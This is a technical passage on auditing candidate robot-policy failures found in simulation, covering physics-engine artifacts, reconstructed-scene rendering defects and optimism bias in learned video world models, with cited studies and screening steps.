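Re-running a candidate with new random seeds won't remove all such errors. An artifact appeared in 41% of LingBot-VA's rollouts on the can task, so new rollouts would keep reproducing it. An error that recurs this often in one type of scene looks just like a weakness of the policy.

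The closest work in software testing, *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023), studies the related problem of tests that fail because their inputs are invalid or unrealistic. In one example, an aircraft autopilot had to reach a target altitude within 500 seconds. The method learned that the autopilot always failed if the nose pointed down and the throttle was nearly closed for the first 300 seconds. No autopilot could climb under those conditions, so the failures didn't reveal a fault. On average, the learned models predicted with 83% accuracy whether a test would fail.

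A similar method could learn that a robot's failures cluster around thin-walled containers. An engineer would then know where to look, but would still have to determine whether the policy or the physics engine caused the failures. Jodat and colleagues likewise rely on experts to decide whether a rule describes spurious failures.

### How to audit a candidate

Suppose a search returns a scenario where the simulated mug leaps off the shelf just after the gripper releases it. An engineer can take four steps to check whether the physics engine caused this.

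1. **Log every physics step.** Run the candidate again while recording the motor commands and the position, velocity and contacts of every object. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, this added 3% to 7% to the running time on RoboDojo's simulator and 23% on LIBERO's. It was considerably slower in SAPIEN, so it makes sense to log only the candidates and not the whole search.
2. **Run a scripted expert in the same scenario.** If the mug also leaps off the shelf for the expert, the engine is the main suspect. An ordinary failure by the expert means less, because its planner may simply have found no usable motion. This happened in 25 of 60 scenes of stacking three bowls. A success doesn't clear the engine either, since the expert may put the mug down in a slightly different place.
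3. **Replay with one setting changed.** First replay the rollout unchanged and check that it matches the recording. Then limit the depenetration velocity for the mug around the moment it leaps. In MuJoCo, the closest equivalent is the time constant of the contacts. If the mug now stays on the shelf, the artifact probably decided the outcome. The same change should have no effect on a few rollouts without suspicious motion.
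4. **Inspect the flagged moment.** A person should check whether the mug moved implausibly and whether the robot was acting sensibly beforehand. The log allows a more precise test, because a real overlap can't deepen faster than the objects move toward each other. On RoboDojo, 15 of 18 checked flags that violated this rule were real artifacts, compared with 8 of 62 flags for contacts less than three millimeters deep.

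If the engine caused the failure, it is best to repair the engine and rerun the policy in the same scenario. Discarding the candidate immediately could lose a real weakness that happened to coincide with an artifact. Leaving the depenetration limit on permanently instead is risky. When Zhou and colleagues did this, LingBot-VA's success rate at placing various objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%.

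A repair also needs testing on each simulator. RoboDojo runs PhysX on the GPU, where false contacts with thin walls come from different code that doesn't use the faulty threshold. In two rollouts that Zhou and colleagues examined, switching to the CPU version of PhysX removed the false contact.

This audit can find physics errors that cause abnormal motion, but it misses those that leave the motion looking normal. If the simulated ceramic is too slippery, the mug slides out of the gripper and falls at a normal speed, so the detector doesn't flag it. Varying the friction, as when moving a candidate inward, can reveal this kind of error, and so can running the test in a second physics engine. Neither check helps if the policy loosened its grip because of an unrealistic image.

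## Finding failures caused by images and reconstructed scenes

Failures caused by bad images don't show up in a physics log, because every object still moves as a real one would. For example, a smear in the rendered view might hide a mug's rim, causing the policy to close the gripper beside it. Any simulator can produce such failures, but reconstructed scenes are especially prone to them because their images are reliable only near the camera positions used to film the real place.

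### How a scene is rebuilt, and what goes wrong

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method that turns a two-to-five-minute video into a simulated workspace in less than an hour, with under 20 minutes of human work.

Software first works out where the camera was in each frame by matching points between frames. It can lose some viewpoints, as *GASE* (2026) notes. It also can't determine size, because a small room filmed from nearby looks like a large one filmed from further away. Jain and colleagues therefore film a printed board of known dimensions along with the scene, while Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic RSR*, use the known shape of the robot. In *Robot-Aligned 3D Gaussian Splatting for Precise Reaching with Wrist-Camera VLA Policies* (2026), reconstructed positions were still off by about one centimeter on average and by up to 3.3 centimeters.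 If an object is displaced in the images but its collision shape is not, the policy reaches for a place where there is nothing to grasp.

The visual layer is usually a Gaussian splat, a very large set of small, soft-edged colored blobs. An optimizer adjusts their positions, sizes, colors and opacities until the rendered images match the video. The color of a pixel is

$$\hat{I} = \sum_k T_k\,\alpha_k\,c_k, \qquad T_k = \prod_{j<k}(1-\alpha_j)$$

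where $k$ counts the blobs from front to back, $c_k$ is a blob's color, $\alpha_k$ is its opacity at that pixel, and $T_k$ is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front of it. One opaque blob near the camera makes $T_k$ almost zero for everything behind it, so a few stray blobs can hide a mug. These strays, known as floaters, tend to arise where few frames constrain the fit. *Vis4GS* (2026) traced one cluster to a single poorly constrained blob that the optimizer had copied again and again. Surfaces that the camera never saw can leave holes.

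The blobs also store the lighting at the time of filming. The mug's shadow on the table becomes part of the table's color and stays there when a search moves the mug, while the simulated mug may cast no shadow. Jain and colleagues suspect that missing shadows and small lighting differences explain much of the gap between simulated and real performance, though they didn't test this separately. Splat images are also sharper than images from a moving camera. *GaussGym* (2025), a simulator for walking robots, adds motion blur by blending several images rendered along the camera's path.

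A splat has no solid surfaces, so the physics engine needs separate collision shapes. An engineer can extract a mesh from the blobs, but then a floater may become an obstacle. In tests of a motion planner, *SplatCtrl* (2026) found that artifacts in a baseline reconstruction registered as false collisions. Movable objects often come from a generative model, which builds a 3D shape from one or more photographs and invents the sides they don't show. The engine then approximates this shape with convex pieces. Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* that such pieces filled the inside of a bowl and a mug. The gripper therefore hits a solid bowl even though the policy's camera shows an empty one.

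Finally, someone has to specify each object's mass and friction. Otherwise, PhysX defaults to a friction coefficient of 0.5 and the density of water throughout the collision shape. If that shape fills in the hollow of a bowl 16 centimeters across and 6 deep, the simulated bowl will weigh about 800 grams, regardless of its real weight.

### Image defects that make policies fail

In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged reconstructed scenes to see how policies would respond. They reconstructed three scenes for two-armed robots with a wide-angle camera on each wrist. For each of three tasks, they ran two π0.5-based policies 80 times in simulation and 20 times on the robot. They then altered only the background blobs, keeping the physics, objects, starting positions and random seeds the same.

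Removing part of the simulated ceiling made policies fail more often. In one scene, the larger of two holes reduced a policy's successes at putting a pen into a box from 25 of 80 rollouts to 7. In another, the smaller hole reduced a policy's successes at putting tape into a box from 15 to 1. The ceiling is irrelevant to both tasks, but the wide-angle cameras capture it. The real room has an intact ceiling, so these failures don show how the robot would perform there. But a policy that depends on the ceiling might also do worse in a room with a different one, which would be worth testing.

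This damage barely changes the study's main measure, which is whether the same policy does better in simulation and on the robot. It did in eight of nine comparisons with intact scenes and in seven of nine with holes or floaters. The comparison that changed had been almost a tie, with 15 successes against 14. Even in the intact scenes, simulated and real success rates differed by 31 percentage points on average.

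Less conspicuous errors can also determine whether a rollout succeeds. *Homeward* (2026) tests a way of converting images from a displaced camera to the view a policy was trained on. In one simulated episode, average pixel error did not predict which converted image would work. The policy failed when the image differed from the training view by an average of 7.0 gray levels, but succeeded when a conversion using the simulator's exact depth and camera data differed by 7.4. The image that led to failure contained a warped second copy of the robot arm and blurred small objects.

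### Whether better reconstructions agree better with the robot

Verma and colleagues built the same two-armed workstation twice in simulation, from the same photographs and video. The "authored" version used measured object sizes, collision shapes chosen for each object, estimated masses and frictions, and the researchers' own splat. The "default" version followed an open-source recipe modeled on *PolaRiS*, with sizes judged by eye and the engine's standard physics. Two policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, attempted five tasks, such as stacking bowls and clearing a table. Each policy attempted each task 20 times in each version and 20 times on the real robot, with partial credit for each stage completed.

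| Measure | Authored | Default | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score error, percentage points | 6.97 | 17.54 | 10.56 (5.03 to 17.11) |
| Gap in how many trials reach each stage, points | 15.90 | 24.23 | 8.32 (1.78 to 16.74) |
| Gap in where trials stop, points | 42.00 | 48.50 | 6.50 (−3.50 to 17.00) |
| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.39 (−0.08 to 0.87) |

The improvement in mean scores is well established, but the improvement in correlation is uncertain because its interval includes zero. The two versions are hard to tell apart on the third row, which matters most for investigating failures. Part of the gap in that row is sampling noise. With five equally common stopping points, two sets of 20 trials would differ by about 25 points even if the simulator were perfect.

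The individual tasks show how a poor reconstruction could mislead a search for failures. When π0.5 had to move a steel cup onto a cutting board, it earned 3.65 of 10 points on the real robot, 3.75 in the authored scene and 0.25 in the default scene. A search in the default scene would have reported near-total failure at a task the robot could partly do. When MolmoAct2 stacked blocks, the simulation missed failures instead. The policy scored zero in 13 of 20 trials on the real robot but in none of the 40 simulated trials. Verma and colleagues suspect that the simulated arm responds to commands differently from the real one, an error that both simulated scenes would share.

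Geometry, texture, scale, collision shapes, physics and scene all changed together, so the study can't show which of them made the difference. The filled bowls may explain why MolmoAct2 scored too low at stacking them in the default scene, but so might their weight or appearance. Verma and colleagues also have a conflict of interest, because they work for Kaedim, whose software produced the authored version, and they built the default version themselves. They used one photograph per object for the default version, while the original recipe uses several. An outside company, Robocurve, ran and graded the real trials.

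In *ReVeal*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used three methods to rebuild the backgrounds of eight workspaces from the same videos, keeping the movable objects and robot settings the same. They ran three policies for 50 rollouts per task in each simulated version and on a real humanoid robot. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.773 with the first method, 0.850 with the second and 0.960 with the third, their own, which adds depth estimates to the fit. The average error in success rate fell from 24.6 to 15.2 to 5.0 percentage points. The background clearly affected how closely simulated success rates matched real ones, but the methods differed in the shape of surfaces such as tabletops as well as in how they looked, so appearance alone may not explain the improvement.

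The usual image scores hardly reflected this improvement. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is based on pixel error, was between 11.7 and 11.8 decibels for all three methods. Across the 24 reconstructions, PSNR had a correlation of 0.51 with how well simulation matched the robot. Comparing real and rendered images with DINOv2, a vision network that some VLAs use to process images, gave a correlation of 0.80. The higher correlation is plausible because a policy acts on the output of such a network rather than directly on pixels.

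Image scores alone are not yet reliable enough for deciding whether to accept or reject a scene. Nishizawa and colleagues used four such scores, not including DINOv2, to try to predict which reconstructions would rank policies incorrectly. The best score was right in 32 of 45 cases, whereas assuming that every reconstruction ranked policies correctly would have been right in 35.

*PolaRiS* achieved an average correlation of 0.9 across six real workspaces, and 0.81 in the worst of them, after a short round of extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes, mixed with real data. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. Verma and colleagues mention no such training, which may be one reason their version of the method did so much worse. As with the extra training in REALM, a failure search would then be testing an altered policy, and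 this one may have learned to ignore rendering errors.

### Why a search is drawn to bad images

Jia and Appia (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how quickly splats deteriorate as the viewpoint moves away from the original photographs. They used ten sets of photographs of everyday scenes, such as a kitchen and a garden. From each set they held back one eighth of the photographs, either evenly spaced or all from one side, and fitted a splat to the rest. In nine of the scenes, the held-back photographs were on average 3.7 degrees from the nearest photograph used for fitting when they were evenly spaced, and 15.2 degrees when they were all from one side.

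They compared the renders with the missing photographs using PSNR, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared pixel error. A drop of ten decibels means ten times the squared error. On the side without photographs, PSNR was 5.8 decibels lower on average, or nearly four times the squared error. In a scene of a counter, it was 11 decibels lower. The missing views weren't simply harder to render, because the gap was the same for 31 photographs that happened to be in both held-out sets. Published image scores usually come from evenly spaced photographs, so they can look excellent for a scene that falls apart 15 degrees to the side.

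A search that moves the camera deliberately places it where nobody filmed. Even if the search changes only the objects, a policy that has begun to go wrong may move a wrist camera to such places. Moving an object can expose a patch of table that it covered during filming, and turning a mug can reveal a side that a generative model made up.

Image artifacts can account for most of the failures found in simulation even when they affect a small part of the search range. Suppose a policy has a real failure rate of 5% throughout the range. The images are good in nine tenths of it, but so poor in the remaining tenth that the simulated failure rate there is 50%. Even random sampling would then find 53% of its failures in the poor tenth, and a search that concentrates on high failure rates would soon spend most of its rollouts there.

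This argument combines results from separate experiments, and its last step is an inference. Jia and Appia measured image quality, and Nishizawa and colleagues measured how defects affect policies, but neither study ran a scenario search. In the closest demonstration, *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately altered splats to deceive object detectors, in some cases only from chosen viewpoints. Their optimizer could edit the splats directly, whereas a scenario search can only find errors already in the reconstruction. To measure the effect, researchers could search one reconstruction for failures, film the workspace again more densely, and count how many of those failures disappear in the new reconstruction.

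Some evidence also suggests that splat images can be quite close to real ones. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports one set of experiments in which policies trained only on splat-rendered images succeeded 86% of the time on real hardware, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. A reconstruction can also hide visual weaknesses as well as create them. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that ordinary splats may not preserve the fine detail that an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to fool a vision network, needs to work.

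### Telling a bad image from a weak policy

If a search moves the camera 20 degrees to the left and the simulated gripper then closes beside the mug, the engineer should first check that the camera settings are correct. Verma and colleagues' automatic checks rejected six complete sets of runs rendered from the wrong camera height, an error that was not apparent from the scores.

The next check, which requires no rendering, is how far the camera was from the nearest filmed view. Within each scene that Jia and Appia tested, image quality fell as this distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.66. An engineer can therefore set a maximum distance and keep the search within it. With a wrist camera, the limit has to apply throughout the rollout, not just at the start. A suitable limit will differ between scenes, and any limit excludes some real failures at unusual camera angles. It is better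 to decide before filming what the search will vary, and then film that whole range.

To test whether the images caused a failure, the engineer has to run the policy again with the same physics and different images. Replaying the recorded motor commands helps expose contact errors but not image errors, because the commands already contain the policy's reaction to the bad image. The gripper would miss the mug again whatever the new images showed. If a floater is visible in front of the mug, the engineer can run the policy about 20 times with it and about 20 times with it deleted, then compare the failure rates.

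If nothing looks obviously wrong, rendering the scene by a second method may help, but a second model fitted to the same video may have the same fault. Jia and Appia found the same deterioration in three kinds of splat and in a neural radiance field, which represents a scene without blobs. Adding photographs taken near the problem view makes the test stronger. If the failure then goes away, the old images probably caused it. If it remains, both versions could still be wrong in the same way, for example because neither gives the mug a shadow.

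A real photograph can help test whether rendering caused a policy to aim beside a mug in simulation. The engineer puts the real mug, arm and camera where they were in simulation just before the error, takes a picture, and gives it to the policy without letting the arm move. If the policy still aims beside the mug, the rendering is not the cause. If it now aims at the mug, the rendering is the most likely cause, provided the objects and camera are in the same places as in simulation.

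Because a policy's output varies, one photograph and one output are not enough. For policies that start from random numbers $z$, let $a(o,z)$ be the motion that the policy plans from image $o$. With $K$ pairs of real and rendered images and $M$ sets of random numbers, the average effect of the rendering is

$$D = \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert a(o_k^{\text{real}},z_m)-a(o_k^{\text{sim}},z_m)\right\rVert$$

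With the same random numbers used for both images, only the images can cause a difference. The engineer should also compute $D$ for ordinary scenarios. If $D$ is much larger for the candidate than for these scenarios, the rendering is probably distorting the policy's behavior there. If $D$ is about the same, the images are less likely to be the cause, although a small but consistent shift toward one side of the mug could still matter.

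*A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment of Chunk-Based VLA Manipulation Policies* (2026) replays simulated commands on the real robot so that the simulated and real arms make the same motion, which is a convenient way to collect such pairs. Only the images from before the first contact are safe to compare, because after that the real mug may have moved differently from the simulated one.

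Small errors can also build up over a rollout in ways that can't be seen in single images. Jain and colleagues tested for this by connecting a real arm to a simulated scene. At each step, the policy received a rendered image, the real arm carried out its command for a fifteenth of a second, and the simulated arm copied the real arm's new position. Performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. In the reverse test, the policy saw real images while the real arm copied the simulated arm's positions, and performance didn't fall. Jain and colleagues concluded that images were the main source of error.

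The objects were simulated in the first test and real in the second, so errors in simulated contact could explain part of the 25%. An engineer who repeats the test on a candidate failure can reduce this problem by looking only at what happens before the gripper touches anything, because contact can't explain why an arm is already heading for the wrong place.

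## Testing failures found in learned video models

A world model has no separate physics engine to keep objects in place. If a mug briefly vanishes from the video, the policy reacts to an empty table, and everything afterward depends on that reaction. Researchers disagree about how much to trust the resulting failures.

### The closed loop

A rollout in a world model starts with a real or edited photograph from each of the robot's cameras. The policy receives these images and outputs a short sequence of actions. The world model then generates the next frames, the policy responds to them with new actions, and the loop continues. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, write one step as

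$$\hat{o}_{t+1:t+H} \sim M_\theta(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, s_{\le t}, a_{\le t}, l)$$

where $M_\theta$ is the world model, $o$ stands for the images so far, $s$ for the robot's joint readings, $a$ for the actions and $l$ for the instruction. The model predicts $H$ frames at a time, and 20 to 30 such segments make up one complete attempt in their benchmark.

A person or a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) then has to judge the outcome from the video, because a world model has no list of object positions that a rule could check. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to score videos on a four-level scale that combines outcome and video quality. It gave the same score as human annotators for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos.

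A learned video model is attractive for scenario search because a tester can change a scene with one sentence. An image editor can add a glass vase or a person's hand next to a mug without anyone building a 3D shape or choosing a friction coefficient. Cloth and liquids, which physics engines handle poorly, need no special treatment, and the robot's failures cause no physical damage.

### The Veo study

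In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind. They fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict four camera views from a starting image and a sequence of planned robot poses. They ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics VLA on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with typos or in another language. Each generated rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. For comparison, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots, some in the altered scenes described below.

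Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, and predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated. The predicted rates were too low, however.

The team also edited the starting images, adding a colored cloth, a small or large plush toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. RoboART had edited images too, but it predicted success without running the policy. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, Veo predicted that the toys would lower the success rate the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar objects the most. When the team rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. The comparison covers only a handful of conditions, so the correlation is uncertain. The videos also suggested that many failures with unfamiliar objects happened because the policy reached for the wrong object.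 Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana.

To search for unsafe behavior, the team generated pairs of images and requests and had a language model keep only those where the scene contained a hazard, judging safety required both the image and the request, and something was ambiguous, such as which of two bottles to pick up. The team then ran the policy on these pairs in Veo. In one video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The real robot did the same when the team recreated both situations with props.

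In these confirmed examples, a search in a video model found behavior that also occurs on hardware. They don't give a reproduction rate, because Choromanski and colleagues don't report how many unsafe videos the search produced, how many they recreated, or how many physical trials they ran. Both examples depend mainly on where the arm goes. Veo had to show the gripper moving toward the block or the laptop lid, but didn't have to predict whether a grip would hold. The tapered mug would be a harder test. Choromanski and colleagues name contact with small objects as a remaining weakness, and one of their videos shows an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles another.

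### Why video models expect success

Other researchers have found the opposite error to Veo's low predictions. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, use the term "optimism bias" for a world model's tendency to show success after actions that should fail. They attribute it to the training data. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so in training, a gripper closing near a mug was nearly always followed by a lifted mug. A model can then predict most videos correctly from the opening image alone, with little regard for the actions. They express this idea as

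$$p(\hat{v} \mid o_0, a) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\hat{v} \mid o_0)\; p_{\text{residual}}(\hat{v} \mid o_0, a)$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the generated video, $o_0$ the opening image and $a$ the actions. The first factor is how likely the video is given the scene, and the second is how well it fits the actions. If the first strongly favors success, a command to open the gripper halfway to the shelf may change almost nothing.

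*MiraBench* measures the bias by altering successful actions in six ways, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early, and counting how often the generated video shows the resulting failure. Six of the twelve model configurations tested take motor commands, the same output a policy produces. Their videos showed 13% to 49% of the failures.

After further training on successful demonstrations, the smaller version of the world model DreamDojo showed 92% of tasks completed when given correct actions, up from 14%, but the share of failures it preserved fell from 49% to 23%. Part of that drop may only reflect how rarely the original model showed any task completed. The larger version preserved fewer failures, 13% with or without the extra training.

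The bias also appears when a policy is in the loop. Ma and colleagues compared world models from a public competition with a real robot on four tasks and found that the models often overestimated the policy's success. Their own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real success rates. It keeps a memory of earlier frames and receives the robot's planned motion as a map aligned with the image.

### Testing and repairing a model with known failures

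Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured the bias using actions whose outcomes they had verified in the LIBERO simulator. They created these actions by altering successful demonstrations from some point onward, with varying severity. On LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks, 484 of the altered sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded. They then gave the sequences to Cosmos Policy, a video model that also outputs a score for expected success, called a value.

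The released model gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of failing sequences, a share called "value optimism." Its AUROC (called AUC in *ROBOGATE*) was 0.497, so its values separated failures from successes no better than guessing. On LIBERO-10, another set of tasks, value optimism was only 2.5%, but the model also gave low values to 99.7% of the successes. Low value optimism can therefore mean that a model predicts failure for almost everything.

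To repair the model, Xu and colleagues trained it further on its original data plus 242 verified failures and 580 altered sequences that had succeeded. They left its architecture and training objective unchanged. From the published rates, one can work out what would have happened if an engineer had treated every value of 0.5 or less as a candidate failure:

| | Released model | After repair |
|---|---|---|
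| Value optimism | 79% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.497 | 0.743 |
| Real failures predicted to fail | 101 of 484 | 338 of 484 |
| Real successes predicted to fail (false alarms) | 365 of 1,196 (31%) | about 454 of 1,196 (38%) |
| Share of predicted failures that were real | 22% | 43% |
| Lift | 0.75 | 1.48 |

The base failure rate among these sequences was 29%. An engineer who tried only the failures predicted by the released model would have found fewer real ones than by choosing sequences at random. The repair roughly doubled the share of predicted failures that were real, but it also added false alarms, mostly on sequences with a tilted wrist.

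The 30% figure comes from the best of four repaired models, which averaged 38%. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations that were not in the original training data. The repair also did little for objects that slip while the arm carries them, which is how the mug fails. For these failures, the repaired model's AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.68 for a control model given the same amount of extra training on the original data, although the test contained only 12 such failures.

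The effect of the repair depended on the kind of failure used in training. In a matched comparison, training on 140 altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successful and failing sequences, compared with 0.014 when training on 140 of a policy's own failures. One plausible reason is that an altered demonstration begins exactly like a successful one, so a model can't predict the outcome from the scene alone. However, the two sets also differed in the types and timing of the failures.

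Xu and colleagues then tested the repair on a physical Franka arm whose task was to pick up a cup and put it down. They used Ctrl-World, which outputs only video, and counted a prediction as optimistic if its final frame was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. They ran two evaluations, each with 15 action sequences that had failed on the arm. A model trained only on successful demonstrations was optimistic in 27 of the 30 cases (15 and 12 in the two evaluations), and the repaired model in 10 (6 and 4). AUROC over both evaluations rose from 0.67 to 0.90.

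Three people also watched videos from the first evaluation without seeing the real outcomes. By majority vote, they judged that 8 of the 15 videos from the model before repair showed success, while the automatic measure counted 13. They saw success in none of the repaired model's videos, while the automatic measure counted 6. The improvement was real, but the automatic measure exaggerates the bias.

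The repair used 90 physical failures for this one task, and training on the cup didn't help the model with picking up cubes. A team that wants to save robot time by searching for failures in a video model may first have to spend much of that time producing physical failures for each task.

### The wrong stage and the wrong boundary

A model can also predict the right number of failures but show them at the wrong point in the task. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a reference simulator, RoboTwin. Five policies attempted each of 20 tasks 50 times in RoboTwin and in the world models, and annotators marked the stage at which each failed rollout went wrong.

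The model DW05 tracked differences in the policies' success rates best, with an average correlation of 0.597, but its correlation for how often they failed at each stage was only 0.052. The other six models tracked success rates weakly or not at all, with correlations from −0.307 to 0.260. Chance explains little of these low correlations, because a second set of runs in RoboTwin matched the first with correlations of 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for failure rates at each stage.

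In one task, the robot had to arrange blocks by size. In RoboTwin, the FastWAM policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of rollouts and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, it failed while grasping the block in 6% of rollouts and while placing it in 46%. An engineer relying on DreamDojo would have tried to fix the placing instead of the grasping, which was the main weakness.

Zhang and colleagues also selected 60 pairs of scenes that differed only in an object's position, orientation or size. Within each pair, a policy's success rate in RoboTwin differed by at least 30 percentage points. Across the seven models, 400 of 420 predicted differences (95.2%) were too small, and many had the wrong sign. For changes in orientation, the best model identified the harder scene in only 59% of cases. Turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate in RoboTwin from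 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points.

This is a serious problem for a search that moves toward lower success rates. Noise hides the differences if they are too small, and the search moves away from the real failures if they have the wrong sign. Moving a candidate deeper into the failure region could fail for the same reason. Veo may do better, but it was not among the seven models, and its developers report success rates without failure stages.

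### Missed failures and false failures

Optimism hides real failures, but other defects in generated video can create false ones. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had annotators look for visible defects in videos that several world models generated from 160 altered action sequences. Across four existing models, the share of videos with an object defect, such as an object disappearing or splitting in two, ranged from 4% to 49%. A good policy can fail in the video because the object it needs has disappeared. The share with an implausible interaction ranged from 8% to 54%. In some of these, an object rose with the gripper after a missed grasp, which makes a failure look like a success.

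Long rollouts drift because the model builds each segment on frames it generated earlier. Ma and colleagues compared 40-second generated rollouts with real recordings. For the video model SVD, PSNR fell from 14.1 decibels in the first eight seconds to 6.9 in the last eight, about a fivefold increase in squared error. In several models, the viewpoint shifted and objects turned into other objects. A failure that first appears after half a minute is therefore more suspect than one in the first few seconds.

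The reproduction rate depends on both kinds of error. Let $b$ be the base failure rate on the robot, $h$ the share of real failures that the model also shows as failures, and $f$ the share of real successes that it shows as failures. Then

$$\text{reproduction rate} = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

Optimism lowers $h$, while drift and vanishing objects raise $f$. Lift exceeds 1 only if $h$ is larger than $f$. In the LIBERO-Goal experiment, the repaired model had an $h$ of 0.70 and an $f$ of 0.38. If a policy failed only 10% of the time and these values stayed the same, 17% of the predicted failures would be real. The share could be even lower for candidates found by a search, because searches also favor scenes in which the video breaks down.

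As with contact errors, missed and false failures partly cancel in average success rates. In a test against RoboTwin, the finished *DreamTrue* model overestimated the overall success rate by only 0.4 percentage points, but its error for individual combinations of task, policy and difficulty averaged 7.1 points. Veo's low predicted success rates show only that false failures outnumbered missed ones, so it may still have missed some.

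Measuring $h$ and $f$ takes the same paired trials as for a physics simulator, including scenarios in which the video shows success.

### How to confirm a candidate

If a generated video shows the arm dropping the tapered mug on the way to the shelf, the engineer should first generate about 20 more rollouts from the same opening images, with new seeds for both the policy and the video model. Someone should watch them all and note the stage of any failure and whether any object vanishes, changes or appears. If the drop doesn't recur, or recurs only in videos with such defects, it isn't worth testing on the robot.

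Next, the engineer checks whether the frames follow the actions. The commanded poses and the camera's position determine where the gripper should appear in each frame, so the engineer can compare that path with the gripper's path in the video. *DreamTrue* and *GigaWorld-1* both score the match with normalized dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two paths while allowing for differences in timing. Because this allowance can hide a delay, it also helps to measure the distance between the expected and generated gripper positions in each frame. In one test of *DreamTrue*, this distance averaged 4.6 pixels in images 320 pixels wide, after the team had corrected the recorded camera positions.

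Even if the arm in a generated video follows its commands, the mug may not respond to the arm. To test this, the engineer can take a sequence that carried an ordinary mug to the shelf on the real robot and generate one video with the original commands and another in which the gripper opens halfway. The mug should arrive in the first and fall in the second. If it arrives in both, the model is ignoring the actions, and its prediction for the tapered mug is weak evidence. Xu and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in a version of Cosmos Policy for a two-armed robot. When they froze or reversed the actions in 40 recorded episodes, or opened both grippers, the model's predicted values changed by less than 0.01.

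The engineer can physically rebuild a candidate that passes these checks. The edited image doesn't specify the mug's weight or surface, so the engineer has to choose them and should try more than one combination. Before running the robot, it helps to photograph the rebuilt scene and generate another 20 rollouts from the photographs. If the new rollouts don't show the drop, something in the edited image probably caused it. If they do, the engineer can run the policy on the real arm with the tapered mug, with an ordinary mug, and in a few scenes where the video model predicted success.

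## Screening candidates before using the robot

A search can return hundreds of candidate failures, too many for an engineer to inspect the physics log and images of each one. Screening uses standard, low-effort checks to discard doubtful candidates before any physical trial. The checks below are ordered from least to most effort, and a candidate that passes one goes on to the next.

| Check | What the engineer runs | What a pass means | What a fail means |
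|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | About 20 rollouts of the same scenario | The policy really does fail more often here than in ordinary scenarios, at least in this simulator | The original failure was probably bad luck |
| Scripted expert | A few runs of a program that reads exact object positions from the simulator | The task is physically possible in the simulated scene | The task may be impossible, the physics engine may be at fault, or the program may be too limited |
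| Randomized properties | About 50 rollouts with varied mass, friction, delay and camera pose | The failure doesn't depend on one exact setting | The failure occurs only at certain values, which may or may not be the real ones |
| Second physics engine | About 20 rollouts in a copy of the scene in another simulator | The failure doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the first engine | At least one of the engines is wrong, but it is unclear which |

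### New seeds and a scripted expert

Rerunning each scene even once can remove many candidates. Zhou and colleagues ran LingBot-VA twice on 675 scenes from 40 RoboTwin tasks. The outcomes matched in 629 scenes (93%), but most of those matches were successes. In the other 46 scenes, the policy failed once and succeeded once. The 40 tasks had at most 146 failures in total, so at least 31% of the failures didn't recur. The second run used different graphics cards and slightly different software, which may explain part of this. On the task of placing a can in a basket, 15 of 37 scenes had mixed results over repeated runs.

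The scripted expert checks whether a scenario is feasible. If the mug is out of the arm's reach, every policy will fail, so the failure isn't evidence of a flaw in the policy being tested. Jodat and colleagues found a similar case in software that divides a router's bandwidth among classes of traffic. Tests failed whenever three of the classes together used more than 75% of their combined maximum, and a specialist confirmed that no design could have handled that load. An engineer who finds such a rule can exclude the scenarios it covers from later searches. The rule can still be used for safety, for example by making the robot refuse mugs above a certain weight.

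One success by the expert proves that the task is possible, but a failure is harder to interpret, as in the audit for physics errors. To collect 40 scored rollouts of putting an object in a cabinet, RoboTwin skipped scenes 272 times because its expert had failed. Before rejecting a candidate because the expert failed, an engineer can try another policy or steer the simulated arm by hand.

The expert also doesn't use the cameras, so it would put the mug on the shelf even in complete darkness. Someone therefore has to look at the rendered images and judge whether they contain enough information to do the task.

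### Randomized physics and camera poses

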